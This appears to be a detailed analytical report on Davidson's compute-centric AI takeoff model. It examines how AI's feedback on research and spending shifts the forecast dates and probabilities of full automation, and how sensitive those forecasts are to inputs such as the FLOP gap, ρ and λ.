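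Someone sceptical about AI's effect on GDP could still accept part of the spending feedback. Davidson points out that even if AI did little for some parts of the economy, it could plausibly increase the number of chips that factories produce.

### Why some accounts give 2040

Some accounts of the same model put full automation at about 2040, with 20% of tasks automated in about 2036 and a takeoff of about three and a half years. The most likely reason for the difference is an option in the simulation that lets AI make up for a smaller training run by thinking for longer.

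An AI can often do better on a problem if it produces many answers and submits the best. Davidson cites an OpenAI result in which producing 100 solutions to a maths problem and choosing the best helped as much as making the model 30 times larger. A company might therefore train an AI with a tenth of the computation needed for full automation, then give it 100 times as long to think about each task.

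Making up for a smaller training run with longer thinking would normally take a lot of computation, but the best-guess inputs imply that far more than enough will be available for running AI by the time training runs get large. A footnote in Open Philanthropy's version gives an example. Suppose the largest training run reaches 1e34 FLOP, a hundredth of the full requirement, and there is enough computation to run 100 billion copies of the AI that a full-sized run would have produced. If the company instead uses that computation to let the smaller AI think for longer, it might get as much work done as a billion copies of the better AI would. That is 99% fewer copies than it could have run after a full-sized training run, but still far more workers than the whole field of AI research has today.

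Davidson thinks this trade could cut the training run needed for full automation by a factor of 10 to 1,000, possibly more. Including it brings the best-guess date forward about five years, from 2044 to 2039. That is within a year of 2040, so the trade is large enough to account for the difference. It may not be the only cause, because the inputs seem to have changed between versions of the model. For example, wake-up is still 3% of tasks in one footnote but 6% in the main text.

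The five years partly depend on the feedback. At the average speed of the five-year takeoff, a training requirement 10 to 1,000 times lower would save only about one to four years, and less if the saving came at the end, when effective compute grows fastest. The rest presumably comes from automating research sooner. According to the *Takeoff speeds report*, the trade allows AI to take over software research much earlier, because so much compute is available to run it.

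It would therefore be a mistake to add six or seven years to 2040 to get the date without feedback. With the trade included, AI takes over research earlier, so removing the feedback could delay full automation by more than seven years. But a lower requirement saves more time when effective compute grows slowly, which would shorten that delay. If effective compute grows 2.2 times a year, as it does with human investment alone, a requirement ten times lower saves about three years, compared with little more than one year at the growth rate in the run with automation. Finding out which effect is larger would require running the simulation with the trade on and automation off.

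## How much of the probability by 2036 comes from the feedback?

Davidson's Monte Carlo analysis implies about a 29% chance that full automation arrives by the start of 2036. Without the research and spending feedbacks, the chance would probably be around 15%, so they account for about half of the 29%. The 29% is interpolated from published percentiles. The 15% is this report's estimate, because Davidson and Epoch AI do not seem to have published a Monte Carlo run with automation switched off. The true figure without the feedbacks could easily be as low as 10% or as high as 18%.

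### How the computer draws the inputs

For each of the 10,000 runs, the computer draws most inputs in two stages. It first picks the conservative or aggressive side of the best guess with even odds, then picks a value between the best guess and the setting on that side. The second draw is uniform on a logarithmic scale, so a value between 2 and 4 is as likely as one between 1 and 2. For the returns to software research, half the draws fall between 0.8 and 1.25 and half between 1.25 and 5.

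Davidson takes the whole probability distribution for the training requirement from Bio Anchors and raises it by a factor of ten, as he does for his best guess. He also lowers the chance that training would take more computation than evolution did, from 10% to 4%.

Because the inputs are correlated, favourable values tend to occur in the same runs, and more runs finish very early than if each input were drawn independently. For example, a low training requirement tends to come with faster growth in investment, since spending then starts from a lower base. Davidson thinks he set the correlations too high. If so, the 29% may be somewhat too high as well.

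Rejecting draws that imply AI could already automate too much has the opposite effect on some early runs. Suppose the computer draws a training requirement of 1e28 FLOP and a gap of 100,000. AI that can do 20% of tasks would then need only 1e23 FLOP, but the largest training run in 2022 had already used about 3e24, and AI plainly could not do a fifth of all cognitive work that year. The computer then has to draw a narrower gap. Davidson keeps the training requirement fixed because Cotra had already adjusted her distribution for the fact that nobody seemed close to training transformative AI, and redrawing it would count the same evidence twice.

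These rejections lower the median gap from 10,000 to about 2,000. They have the most effect when the requirement is low, because only narrow gaps are then accepted. In the runs that reach full automation early, AI therefore tends to become useful only shortly before it can do everything, so the feedback has little time to take effect.

### From percentiles to a probability for 2036

Davidson's median requirement of 1e36 FLOP is higher than some other people's, so he repeated the analysis with a distribution whose median is about 1e31. The dates below show when full automation begins, in decimal years (2032.7 is around September 2032).

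| Share of runs that have reached full automation | Standard requirements | Lower requirements |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2025.7 | 2024.8 |
| 10% | 2029.6 | 2027.0 |
| 20% | 2032.7 | 2028.6 |
| 50% | 2043.3 | 2033.7 |
| 80% | 2070.3 | 2044.1 |
| 90% | 2100 or later | 2054.9 |

With the standard requirements, the probability rises by 30 points in the 10.6 years between the 20th percentile and the median, or about 2.8 points a year. The start of 2036 is 3.3 years after the 20th percentile, so the probability by then is 29%. The same method gives 57% for the lower requirements. Both figures are probably a couple of points too low, because the method assumes the dates are spread evenly between the two percentiles, when they are more concentrated near the earlier one. Counting the whole of 2036 would raise the figures to 32% and 60%.

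Some of this probability is for dates that have already passed. Between 3% and 4% of the standard runs, and about 9% of those with lower requirements, reach full automation before October 2026. Excluding those runs reduces the probabilities to about 27% and 52%. But the model's growth rates have also turned out to be wrong, and it would be odd to correct only for the dates, so the estimates below start from the original 29% and 57%.

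It is also somewhat unclear which version of the results to use. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives a median of 2045 for AGI and 3.6 years for the length of takeoff, compared with 2043 and 2.9 years in Davidson's summary. The 3.6 years applies only to runs that reach AGI before 2100, but a restriction like that can't explain the later AGI date, because it would make the median earlier. In the results table on the same website, *Monte Carlo analysis*, 89% of runs reach full automation before 2100, and leaving out the other 11% would move the median to about 2041. The discrepancy more likely comes from different versions of the inputs or the code. If every date in the distribution were two years later, the probability by 2036 would fall from 29% to 24%.

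### The published runs without automation

The website carries four sets of results, which Epoch AI lists as the two Monte Carlo analyses, a test of which inputs matter most, and a comparison of scenarios. None of them is a Monte Carlo run without automation, and Epoch AI's instructions for the public code do not include a command for one. The nearest thing is an appendix to the *Takeoff speeds report*, where Davidson reran five single scenarios without the effects of automation. He gives the length of takeoff in years, but no dates:

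| Scenario | Economic tasks, with automation | Economic tasks, without | Research tasks, with automation | Research tasks, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short timeline, best guess | 3.7 | 16.5 | 4.4 | 8.8 |
| Medium timeline, best guess | 5.0 | 14.0 | 5.5 | 12.5 |
| Long timeline, best guess | 15.7 | 63.6 | 18.0 | 56.8 |
| Medium timeline, aggressive | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Medium timeline, conservative | 27.0 | 46.5 | 32.3 | 49.4 |

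The timeline sets the training requirement and the gap, while "best guess", "aggressive" and "conservative" describe the other inputs. Even for the central comparison, the medium best-guess scenario, the published figures differ. The time without automation is 14 years here but 12 in Davidson's summary.

Davidson's overall factor of 2.5 is close to the average of the ten comparisons, which range from 1.5 to 4.5. The effect is largest in the short-timeline scenario, which is also the most relevant to 2036. In that scenario, removing automation lengthens the takeoff by almost 13 years for economic tasks, but by less than four and a half years for research tasks.

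The probable reason is a shortage of computation to run the AI. If the training requirement is low, AI may be able to do all cognitive work before there are enough chips to run the copies needed for full automation. Research employs far fewer people, so automating it takes far fewer copies. Davidson notes in the *Takeoff speeds report* that his simpler calculations assume there is enough computation to run AI, and that this assumption fails when training requirements are low.

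With automation on, the shortage is short-lived because AI quickly improves both chips and algorithms. In the *Monte Carlo analysis*, the 20th-percentile date for AI that can perform every task is 2032.2, half a year before the corresponding date for full automation. At the median, the gap is only a tenth of a year. If people had to make up the shortage without AI's help, the half-year gap at the 20th percentile could grow to several years.

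### How much later would the early runs finish?

The simplest way to estimate the probability without feedback is to delay every run by the same number of years. If removing the feedback delays full automation by five years, only the runs that now finish before 2031 would still finish before 2036. This gives the following probabilities, all calculated here from the published percentiles:

| Delay | Standard requirements | Lower requirements |
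|---|---|---|
| None | 29% | 57% |
| 3 years | 21% | 46% |
| 4 years | 18% | 40% |
| 5 years | 15% | 34% |
| 6 years | 11% | 28% |

Without the feedback, full automation comes six or seven years later in the central forecast. The delay is smaller in most runs that reach full automation early, because their takeoffs are shorter. If a two-year takeoff becomes 2.5 times as long, it lasts five years, and full automation comes only three years later.

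The percentile dates allow a slightly better estimate. In the *Monte Carlo analysis*, takeoff starts in 2027.7 at the 10th percentile and 2030.0 at the 20th, and ends in 2029.6 and 2032.7 at the same percentiles. These takeoffs last 1.9 and 2.7 years if each pair of dates describes a single run. They may not, since the start and end dates are ranked separately, but early starts and early finishes should mostly go together. Making both takeoffs 2.5 times as long moves the end dates to about 2032.5 and 2036.8. Interpolating between those dates suggests that about 18% of runs would still reach full automation by the start of 2036, with the last of them finishing nearly four years later than it otherwise would have.

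The short-timeline scenario suggests a larger effect. If takeoff becomes 4.5 times as long, even the run at the 10th percentile reaches full automation slightly after 2036, so the probability drops to just under 10%.

The answer is probably between these two estimates. The factor of 4.5 comes from a scenario with best-guess investment, but many runs that finish before 2036 have faster investment, which shortens takeoff whether or not AI helps. With aggressive inputs and a medium timeline, removing automation delays the end of takeoff by only half a year. However, a factor of 2.5 may be too low for runs in which copies are scarce.

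It also leaves out AI's help before takeoff starts. At the 20th percentile, AI can do a fifth of research tasks in 2028.9, about a year before it can do a fifth of tasks in the economy. If that year's progress would have taken 18 months without AI's help, the 18% falls to about 17%.

Without the two feedbacks, a reasonable middle estimate of the probability is 15%, the same as for a uniform delay of five years. The feedbacks would then account for about 14 of the 29 percentage points, though anything from 11 to 19 points fits the published results.

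For the lower requirements, the median takeoff is 1.7 years. Making it 2.5 times as long, with some allowance for earlier help in research, delays full automation by about three years and lowers its probability by 2036 from 57% to 46%. If takeoff is 4.5 times as long, the delay is about six years and the probability falls to 28%. Shortages of copies should be more common when requirements are low, so the larger reduction is harder to dismiss here.

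These estimates all remove both the research feedback and the spending feedback. In the central forecast, spending may account for a quarter to a third of the years saved. If the same split holds in the early runs, removing only the research feedback would delay full automation in those runs by about three and a half years and leave a probability of about 19%. The research feedback would account for roughly 10 of the 29 percentage points. Both the split and its use for the early runs are guesses, and the spending feedback may matter less in runs where AI has little time to raise GDP.

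### Why the earliest runs need the feedback least

A run of the model can finish early without much help from AI if its training requirement is low and spending on training grows quickly. Davidson's central dates are 2038 for a requirement of 1e33 FLOP and 2044 for 1e36, or about two years for each factor of ten. Extending that trend suggests that the requirement must be about 1e32 FLOP or lower for a run to finish by 2036 with the other inputs at their best guesses.

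Spending can grow especially quickly at this stage because even the largest training run starts out using a tiny share of the world's computation. Davidson estimated in 2023 that companies could increase that share by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, and he expected the possible increase to shrink to a factor of 10 to 100 by 2030. While the share is rising, human investment alone multiplies effective compute by about five each year, compared with about 2.5 afterwards.

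Suppose the training requirement is 1e30 FLOP and investors had recognized AI's value in 2022. At a factor of five a year, training runs would grow from 3e24 to 1e30 effective FLOP in about eight years, reaching the requirement by 2030 without any help from AI. If the gap were a factor of 100, investment alone would close it in two or three years. AI's help could then bring forward the final system's training by at most that much, although it could still affect the number of copies.

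The feedback makes more difference in runs with somewhat higher requirements, where human effort alone would lead to full automation in about 2037 to 2041. Saving a few years in those runs is enough to move full automation to before 2036. In runs that would otherwise finish in the 2060s, the feedback may save many more years and still not raise the probability of full automation by 2036.

### Why the shares do not add up to 100%

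If the feedbacks account for half the probability, other factors can still account for more than half, because the same run can depend on both. Suppose a run reaches full automation in 2034, but would reach it in 2038 if only the feedbacks were removed, or if only the surge in investment after wake-up were removed. Removing either one makes the run miss 2036, so each gets full credit for that run.

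The opposite can happen too. A run that finishes in 2031 might finish in 2035 if either the feedbacks or the surge were removed, and in 2039 if both were. Removing one cause at a time would suggest that neither mattered to whether the run finished by 2036, even though it needed at least one of them to do so.

The two sets of training requirements show the size of this effect. With a five-year delay standing in for the loss of the feedbacks, the probabilities by 2036 are:

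| | Without feedbacks | With feedbacks |
|---|---|---|
| Standard requirements | 15% | 29% |
| Lower requirements | 34% | 57% |

Starting from a probability of 15%, the feedbacks alone add 14 percentage points and the lower requirements alone add 19. Adding both gains to the 15% would give 48%, but making both changes together gives 57%. The extra nine points depend on both changes, and there is no neutral way to divide them. The feedbacks add 14 points if one assumes the higher requirements and 23 if one assumes the lower ones.

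### How this compares with Bio Anchors

Bio Anchors has no feedback from AI to research, so its probability for 2036 offers a rough check. Its median date is 2053. Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors*, reports that the model gave less than a 10% chance of dates as early as today's median forecast, and treats 2030 as typical of current opinion. A straight line from 10% in 2030 to 50% in 2053 passes through 20% in 2036. Since the 10% is an upper limit, the probability for 2036 was more likely between 15% and 20%.

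That range is for transformative AI. At Cotra's growth rates, full automation would take three to four years longer, which would lower her model's probability to roughly 10%. That is about 19 points below Davidson's 29%.

The feedbacks don't account for all of those points. Without automation, Davidson's model would still have its larger training budgets, the surge in investment after wake-up and the option of longer thinking, so it should give a probability somewhat above 10%. This favors an estimate of 15% over one of 10%, but only weakly, because the Bio Anchors figure is itself estimated from two points on a curve.

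Cotra's training requirements have held up better than her dates. She averaged several very different estimates, including one of about 1e45 FLOP for all the computation done by animal brains during evolution. Others started from the human brain and varied the length of the tasks an AI would have to learn. As Astral Codex Ten points out, AI can already do most tasks that take people a few seconds but is still nowhere near doing everything, which rules out the shortest length. Tasks lasting years also seem unnecessary, since people can split most projects into shorter pieces. That leaves the brain-based estimates for tasks lasting hours to days, which are close to the average of all her estimates, so dropping the others would barely change her forecast.

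The article leaves open whether this was good design or luck. Cotra's average agrees with what now looks plausible, but this doesn't test the requirement itself, because nobody has yet trained an AI that can do all cognitive work.

According to Astral Codex Ten, Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it has grown 10.7-fold. Most of the error was in algorithms, which they expected to improve by about 30% a year but which improved by about 200%. In 2025 John Crox put growth rates from Epoch AI's data into Davidson's model and got a date of 2030 for AGI. The Astral Codex Ten article also judges that AI's help with its own development had barely begun to have an effect. If so, nearly all of the faster growth came from people and money.

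Faster growth of this kind raises the probability by 2036 and makes the feedback less necessary. At 10.7-fold a year, training runs would go from 3e24 effective FLOP in 2022 to 1e36 in about 2033, even if AI never gave researchers more help than it has so far. Companies probably can't increase their spending fast enough to sustain that rate for 11 years. But if they came close, many runs of the model that now need the feedback to reach full automation by 2036 would do so without it.

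## What dates result when the feedback is weakened?

Removing all of AI's help with research moves the model's central date to about 2050 or 2051. If AI does help but the model overstates how much, the date should fall between the original central date and this one. That intermediate date is hard to get from the model because none of the five inputs that affect the strength of the research feedback affects only the feedback. These inputs are the effective FLOP gap, ρ, the penalty for parallel work, the returns to software research, and how much easier research is to automate than other work. Several of them also change how fast human researchers make progress, and the gap also affects when investment in AI speeds up.

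Most of the runs below start from the playground's best-guess settings, which give full automation in 2040 rather than 2044. Most of that difference probably comes from the option to substitute longer thinking for a larger training run, which is on by default in the public playground. *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, an outside assessment of a draft of Davidson's report, notes that this option was off in the draft version and urges him to turn it on.

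The project's website also has what Epoch AI calls a "superficial sensitivity analysis" of which inputs matter most. It changes one input at a time and keeps the others at their defaults. The outside reviewer considers this potentially misleading because an input may matter much more in some scenarios than in others. The penalty for parallel work is a good example of such an input. The reviewer suggests averaging each input's effect over many values of the other inputs and testing inputs in pairs.

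### Narrowing the gap

Narrowing the gap weakens the feedback, because AI then becomes useful only shortly before it can do everything. Davidson's aggressive value for the gap is a factor of 10, his best guess is 10,000, and his conservative value is about 100 million. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* describes his full distribution as running from 10 to 1 billion, with the most weight around 10,000.

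With the final requirement fixed at 1e36 FLOP, the curve in Epoch AI's code gives these requirements for partial automation:

| Effective FLOP gap | 5% of tasks | 20% of tasks | 50% of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (aggressive) | 1e34.6 | 1e35 | 1e35.4 |
| 10,000 (best guess) | 1e30.6 | 1e32 | 1e33.7 |
| 100 million (conservative) | 1e25.1 | 1e28 | 1e31.4 |

With a gap of 10, AI can't do even 5% of tasks until training runs are within a factor of 23 of the final requirement, so people have to make almost all the progress toward it without AI's help. With the best-guess gap, AI starts helping when training runs are still several hundred thousand times too small. This is why the *Takeoff speeds report* says that, for a fixed final requirement, a faster takeoff means a longer wait for full automation. The outside reviewer found this counterintuitive and recommended a reminder wherever it comes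 up.

Part of the delay comes from the lost research help, and part comes from a later surge in human investment. That surge starts at wake-up, when AI can automate about 6% of tasks, and a narrower gap postpones wake-up. In the table, narrowing the gap from 10,000 to 10 raises the requirement for 5% of tasks about 12,000-fold, so investors follow the old trend for many more years.

The two effects are hard to separate because they start at almost the same time. In the *Monte Carlo analysis*, the median date is 2036.6 for wake-up and 2036.7 for AI that can automate 20% of research tasks. At the 10th and 20th percentiles, the dates are only 0.2 years apart.

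A rough estimate, not a model result, shows how misleading the aggressive gap could be as a way to turn off the feedback. At the growth rates in Bio Anchors, training runs would reach 1e34.6 FLOP in about 2049. If wake-up came only then, the surge in investment and AI's help would have to cover the remaining factor of 23, which might take a year or two. If we allow a couple of years for Davidson's faster growth in spending, full automation would come around 2050. That is about as late as in the version with no AI help, even though the feedback is still running.

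On this curve, the conservative gap implies that AI could already do about 2% of all cognitive tasks in 2022, so the Monte Carlo procedure would reject that gap at this requirement and draw a narrower one.

There is also disagreement about whether Davidson's best guess for the gap is too wide or too narrow, and the outside reviewer thinks it may be too narrow. Some of Davidson's evidence compares performance within a single domain, such as weak and strong players of the board game Go. The reviewer argues that this is little help in estimating how much harder the hardest paid task is for AI than the easiest one. Other evidence gives only lower limits, which Davidson averages, but the reviewer thinks he should give most weight to the highest. Two sources of difficulty might also multiply. If the hardest language task takes 10,000 times as much compute as the easiest, and tasks learned by trial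 and error take another 10,000 times as much, the gap could be a factor of 100 million. If the compute required for full automation is held fixed, a wider gap would strengthen the feedback and bring full automation forward.

### A run with almost no gap

One playground run shows the wake-up problem clearly. It keeps the requirement for automating 20% of tasks at 1e32 FLOP, but assumes that an algorithmic trick, like the step-by-step reasoning that improved earlier language models, is then enough for full automation. The requirement for full automation falls from 1e36 to about 1e32 FLOP, leaving almost no gap between the two.

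Lowering the requirement for full automation 10,000-fold brings it forward by only a little over a year from the default run, to about 2039. Takeoff lasts just over nine months, compared with about three and a half years, but wake-up comes three years later. Subtracting the length of takeoff from each full automation date suggests that AI reaches 20% of tasks roughly a year and a half later than in the default run, although that milestone still needs the same training run.

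The delay comes from how the code links easy and hard tasks. With the best-guess gap, the requirement for automating 5% of tasks is 27 times lower than for 20%. With no gap, the two requirements are equal, so AI can't automate any tasks until it can automate all of them.

An edited version of the code breaks this link. It keeps the requirements for 10% and 5% of tasks at about 14% and 4% of the requirement for 20%, the proportions implied by Davidson's best guesses, even when the gap changes. With this curve, the clever trick has no effect on wake-up and brings full automation forward by 3.4 years, to late 2036 or 2037. The two versions differ by about two years, which is a fair measure of how much the original curve can distort a test of the gap, though it includes some research help that AI would have given before reaching 20% of tasks.

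The original curve behaves just as strangely when the hardest tasks get harder. Suppose someone raises their estimate for full automation to 1e39 FLOP, because they now think AI will need much more trial-and-error training for difficult work, but keeps the requirement for 20% of tasks the same. In the playground, wake-up then comes about two and a half years earlier, because the requirement for 5% of tasks falls about 12-fold. Even raising both requirements can have this effect. Going from 3e29 FLOP with a gap of 100 to 1e33 FLOP with a gap of 100,000 raises the requirement for 20% of tasks about threefold but lowers the requirement for 5% of tasks by a factor of about 3.5, so investors again wake up sooner.

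Davidson replies that if the requirements for different tasks are bunched closely together above 20%, he would expect them to be bunched more closely below 20% too. That seems reasonable as a general tendency, and the edited code is wrong in the opposite way because it assumes no relationship at all. But a tendency doesn't justify an exact formula that makes easy tasks easier whenever hard tasks become harder. In the 1e39 example, the choice of curve also affects the length of takeoff, which is 8.6 years with the original curve and 11 with the edited one.

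The code may also make the early feedback weaker than Davidson's own views imply. He expects the gap between about 1% and 20% of tasks to be at least roughly as large as the gap between 20% and 100%, which is a factor of 10,000 under his best guesses. In the code, the whole range from 0% to 20% spans at most a factor of 100. Adjusting the edited curve to match his stated view brings full automation forward by a little over two years, to about 2038, partly through earlier research help and partly through earlier investment.

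### Stronger bottlenecks

Lowering ρ makes research depend more on the tasks that people still do. The best guess for ρ is −0.5. At −1.25, a value that someone who expects severe bottlenecks might choose, the maximum boost from automating half of research falls from 8 times to 3.5 times, and the maximum boost from automating three-quarters falls from 64 times to 12 times.

Lowering ρ can't turn the feedback off, because the minimum boost doesn't depend on ρ. It matters most late in automation, when companies can run huge numbers of copies and the maximum boost is much higher than the minimum. Lowering ρ is also a cleaner test than narrowing the gap, because it doesn't change the training requirements for wake-up.

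Evidence for a lower ρ might also be a reason to change other inputs. If AI proves harder to fit into existing work than Davidson expects, one might conclude that takeoff will be slow and widen the gap from 10,000 to 10 million, lower ρ to −1.25, and doubt that companies will pay for AI that thinks for a very long time. Widening the gap alone makes full automation arrive earlier. Making all three changes in the playground makes it arrive later than in the default run, even though the final requirement stays at 1e36.

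This run is weaker evidence about bottlenecks than it looks. In Davidson's figures, removing the option of longer thinking delays full automation by about five years, which could account for almost all of the delay in this run. The run does show that his rule about slow takeoffs and early dates holds only if the gap changes and nothing else does. Using the rule to predict real-world dates requires an argument that whatever slows takeoff won't also delay full automation in other ways, and Davidson doesn't give one.

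Davidson also suggests lowering ρ to account for new kinds of work that automation may create and AI cannot do, since the simulation has no way to add tasks. The new tasks would be counted in the final training requirement. But that requirement would then depend on the date of full automation, which the model is supposed to predict. If full automation takes until 2060, new tasks have much more time to appear than if it comes in 2030.

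Experiments are the bottleneck most obviously connected to AI research. Whether they hold back better algorithms depends on how many are needed for each doubling of efficiency. Each doubling halves the computation needed to test a system of the same ability, so a fixed stock of chips is enough unless the number of experiments needed more than doubles each time. Davidson considers such growth unlikely for improvements in efficiency but more plausible for improvements in ability, since more capable systems can take more computation to test. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, he lowers his estimate of software returns at the point of full automation from about 3 to 2 because of the need for experiments.

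### A larger penalty for parallel work

The parameter λ sets the penalty for parallel work, and a smaller λ means a larger penalty. The playground's best-guess value is 0.7. Doubling the amount of research counts as a 62% increase at that value, but only a 7% increase at 0.1.

With best-guess inputs, changing λ from 0.7 to 0.1 delays full automation from 2040 to 2045. The same change delays it from 2027 to 2029 with aggressive inputs, and by more than five years with conservative inputs. A single figure for the importance of λ would therefore be misleading, as the outside reviewer feared.

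These runs come closer than most to switching off the research feedback. In the earlier example of software improving at 31% a year, AI that doubles research input would immediately raise growth to about 51% with λ at 0.7, but only to 33% with λ at 0.1. The resulting delay is five years, close to the six or seven years from removing AI's help altogether. The comparison is imperfect because a λ of 0.1 also weakens the surge in human research after wake-up, and it leaves the spending feedback in place.

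The five-year delay is also surprisingly short for such a large change. If software returns stayed at 1.25 and only λ changed, research growing at 25% a year would improve algorithms by only about 3% a year in the long run, and full automation would probably take decades longer. The simulation therefore seems to raise the returns to match the same historical progress. If so, the delay mainly reflects how slowly progress responds to a sudden increase in research.

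There is some evidence for a λ this low. In 2020, Tamay Besiroglu estimated the corresponding figure for three areas of machine learning at between 0.02 and 0.13. At 0.13, a field with 10 researchers would need another 2,060 to double their effect. A survey of research in many fields by Tiago Neves Sequeira and Pedro Cunha Neves, also from 2020, gives an average of about 0.2. Competing AI companies often work on the same idea in secret, and rivalry between the United States and China leads to more duplicated work. Duplication is common in other industries too, though, so it isn't obvious that AI research suffers from it unusually badly.

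Davidson accepts that his penalty may be too small but doubts that such estimates apply to AI workers. When spending on a field rises quickly, salaries rise too, so the extra money buys less research than it appears to. New recruits may also be less able than existing researchers. In the data, both effects look like a penalty for parallel work, but neither applies to identical copies of an AI.

A large penalty also makes speed more valuable. With λ at 0.1, one AI that thinks a thousand times faster than a person has about a 500-fold advantage over a thousand people working side by side, instead of a tenfold advantage. So a large penalty could weaken the feedback while AI mainly adds workers, then greatly strengthen it once AI can do a whole research project by itself at high speed.

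It isn't clear that the penalty should apply to partial automation. Suppose AI takes over the coding, which used to fill half of each researcher's time, and everyone finishes projects twice as fast. The field has the same number of researchers, who duplicate each other's work no more than before. Treating this as a doubling of the workforce would understate the gain. Some of AI's help will speed up researchers like this and some will resemble hiring more people, so applying a λ of 0.1 to all of it is probably too pessimistic.

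### Lower returns to software research

Davidson's conservative, best-guess and aggressive values for software returns are 0.8, 1.25 and 5. Lower returns reduce the algorithmic progress made by AI and by people in the same proportion, so a later date in a run with lower returns is partly due to slower human progress.

The figures below are this report's own calculations. They separate the two effects for a single doubling of software research, assuming that research would otherwise grow at 25% a year. Chips and spending grow at the same rate in every row, a rate chosen so that effective compute rises tenfold every two years when returns are 1.25.

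| Software returns | Software growth without AI's help | Eventual gain from doubling research | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 20% a year | 1.7 times | 6 months |
| 1.25 | 31% a year | 2.4 times | 9 months |
| 2.5 | 63% a year | 5.7 times | 14 months |
| 5 | 125% a year | 32 times | 20 months |

Using the conservative value instead of the best guess reduces the time saved by about a third. This counts only the first-round savings, before faster progress leads to more automation. Over a whole run, slower human progress could easily cause a longer delay than the weaker feedback does.

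The playground gives full automation in mid-2028 with software returns of 2.5, a training requirement of 3e29 FLOP and a gap of 100. In this run, AI can automate 4% of AI research tasks in 2024 and 32% in 2026. Davidson got the value of 2.5 from the historical data, before he halved it. The early date is weak evidence about the effect of software returns, because the lower training requirement can explain all of it. In Davidson's central forecasts, cutting the requirement by a factor of ten brings full automation forward by about two years. Cutting it from 1e36 to 3e29 FLOP should therefore bring the playground's date forward by about 13 years, to 2027. The narrower gap pushes the date back, and the higher returns bring it forward.

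Some evidence suggests that the model undervalues better algorithms. The outside reviewer compares two designs for language models, the LSTM and the transformer that replaced it. The transformer's advantage grows with the size of the training run, an effect that a model that simply multiplies algorithms by computation would not capture. Extrapolating from runs of 1e24 FLOP to runs of 1e36 increases the advantage another 150-fold. Three more improvements of the same kind would together give a factor of several million. This is a very long extrapolation from a single comparison, but it points towards higher returns.

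If new algorithms do best on larger computers, researchers may find fewer improvements when the supply of chips stops growing. Davidson describes a test with two chess programs, Fritz from 1998 and Stockfish from 2021. Stockfish could match Fritz with about 100 times less computation at the older scale, and with about 500 times less when Fritz had 100 times more computation. Measured in rating points, however, Stockfish's lead was slightly smaller at the larger scale. A slowdown in finding improvements matters mainly for a runaway in software alone, because while AI does only part of the research, companies in the model also buy more and better chips every year.

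### Making research harder to automate

The simulation assumes that AI can take over research slightly earlier than other work. One could weaken the feedback by assuming instead that AI can take over research at the same time as other work, or only after it.

In the *Monte Carlo analysis*, the median head start of research automation over other work is 1.6 years for 20% of tasks, but only 0.4 years for all tasks. Making research as hard to automate as other work would therefore mostly remove early help, when AI does a small share of the work and research output rises by less than a factor of two. A reasonable guess is that this would delay full automation by less than a year. If research were much harder to automate than other work, the delay would be longer, because AI would arrive too late for the stage in which it saves the most time.

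The outside reviewer sees reasons for both views. Research requires deep understanding and originality, which might make it one of the last things AI can do. But much of AI research is programming, and computers can often check programs automatically, which allows almost unlimited training material. Benchmarks give researchers a clear measure of progress, and AI companies have the skill and motivation to reorganise their own work. The reviewer doesn't settle the question, but agrees that it could be important to model a case in which AI that can do practically all software research is much easier to build than AI that can do every cognitive task. In that case, the small head start Davidson gives AI research would make the feedback too weak.

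### The same model with faster growth

*Takeoff speeds update* shows that changing other inputs can move the date more than weakening the feedback does. It reruns Davidson's model with newer trends, in which effective compute grows about 12-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold, and this moves the date from 2040 to late 2034. Lowering the final requirement to 2e32 FLOP alone moves it from 2040 to 2032. Both changes together give late 2028.

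The lower requirement rests on a guess that AI systems from late 2024 could automate 2.5% of AI research tasks. Those systems are at about 1e27 effective FLOP, and automating all tasks would take about 200,000 times as much, so the requirement is 2e32 effective FLOP.

For its detailed scenarios, *Takeoff speeds update* uses a spreadsheet instead of the playground. The spreadsheet leaves out AI's help with research in the early years and adds a speed-up by hand only once AI becomes the main source of better algorithms. Its central scenario still reaches full automation by the end of 2028, about the same time as the full simulation. The comparison is loose because the spreadsheet also slows the growth of computing power and algorithms from 2025. Still, the similar date is consistent with the Monte Carlo results, where runs with fast growth and a low requirement depend less on early help.

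### Delays the model leaves out

All these runs leave out the time it takes to start using AI in research, though Davidson's definition of "readily" allows up to a year for it. He expects the delay to be small, and the reviewer's points about AI companies support that expectation.

In Davidson's toy model, AI's help shortens takeoff from 12 years to 4.8. If the speed of research always depended on what AI could do a year earlier, takeoff would last about 6.3 years, by this report's calculation. As a rough estimate, adding that extra year and a half to the central forecast of 2044 would move full automation to 2045 or 2046. Most of the delay comes near the end of takeoff, when the share of tasks left for people is shrinking fast and AI from a year earlier is a poor substitute for current AI.

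Davidson suggests narrowing the gap to account for the practical difficulty of partial automation. The outside reviewer doubts this can work because, although a narrower gap also shortens takeoff, the course of events may be completely different. In a software runaway, for example, progress can keep accelerating without limit only if the delay between inventing a better AI and using it shrinks towards zero. A fixed delay of even a few months prevents unlimited acceleration, and no choice of gap has the same effect. The reviewer wants Davidson either to include delays directly in the simulation or to explain why they should disappear as AI improves.

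The toy calculation supports this doubt. If practical obstacles mean that AI doesn't yet count as able to do a task, takeoff starts later and looks shorter. If AI can do the task but companies are slow to use it, takeoff lasts longer. Narrowing the gap can represent only the first case, and it also has the unwanted effect of delaying wake-up.

In Davidson's model, people move instantly to the remaining tasks. Davidson considers this a small error for AI research, but it is less realistic in the wider economy, where displaced workers may need retraining, accept less productive jobs or stop working. That would weaken the spending feedback more than the research feedback.

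Companies may also replace people with AI that does less work, because the AI costs much less. In the formula from the earlier section, suppose AI takes over half the tasks but does only half as much work on each as people did, while people put twice as much work into the other half. With ρ at −0.5, total output falls by about 11%. The simulation excludes this case because it counts a task as automated only when AI can replace all the human output. The objection is also stronger for ordinary businesses than for a research laboratory competing to build better AI, which would have little reason to accept worse research to save on salaries.

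Davidson agrees that his assumptions about GDP are "aggressive and unrealistic" but doubts that correcting them would change the dates much. He thinks the share of GDP that people are willing to invest in AI matters more. But he thinks slow adoption would make a big difference if it delayed wake-up.

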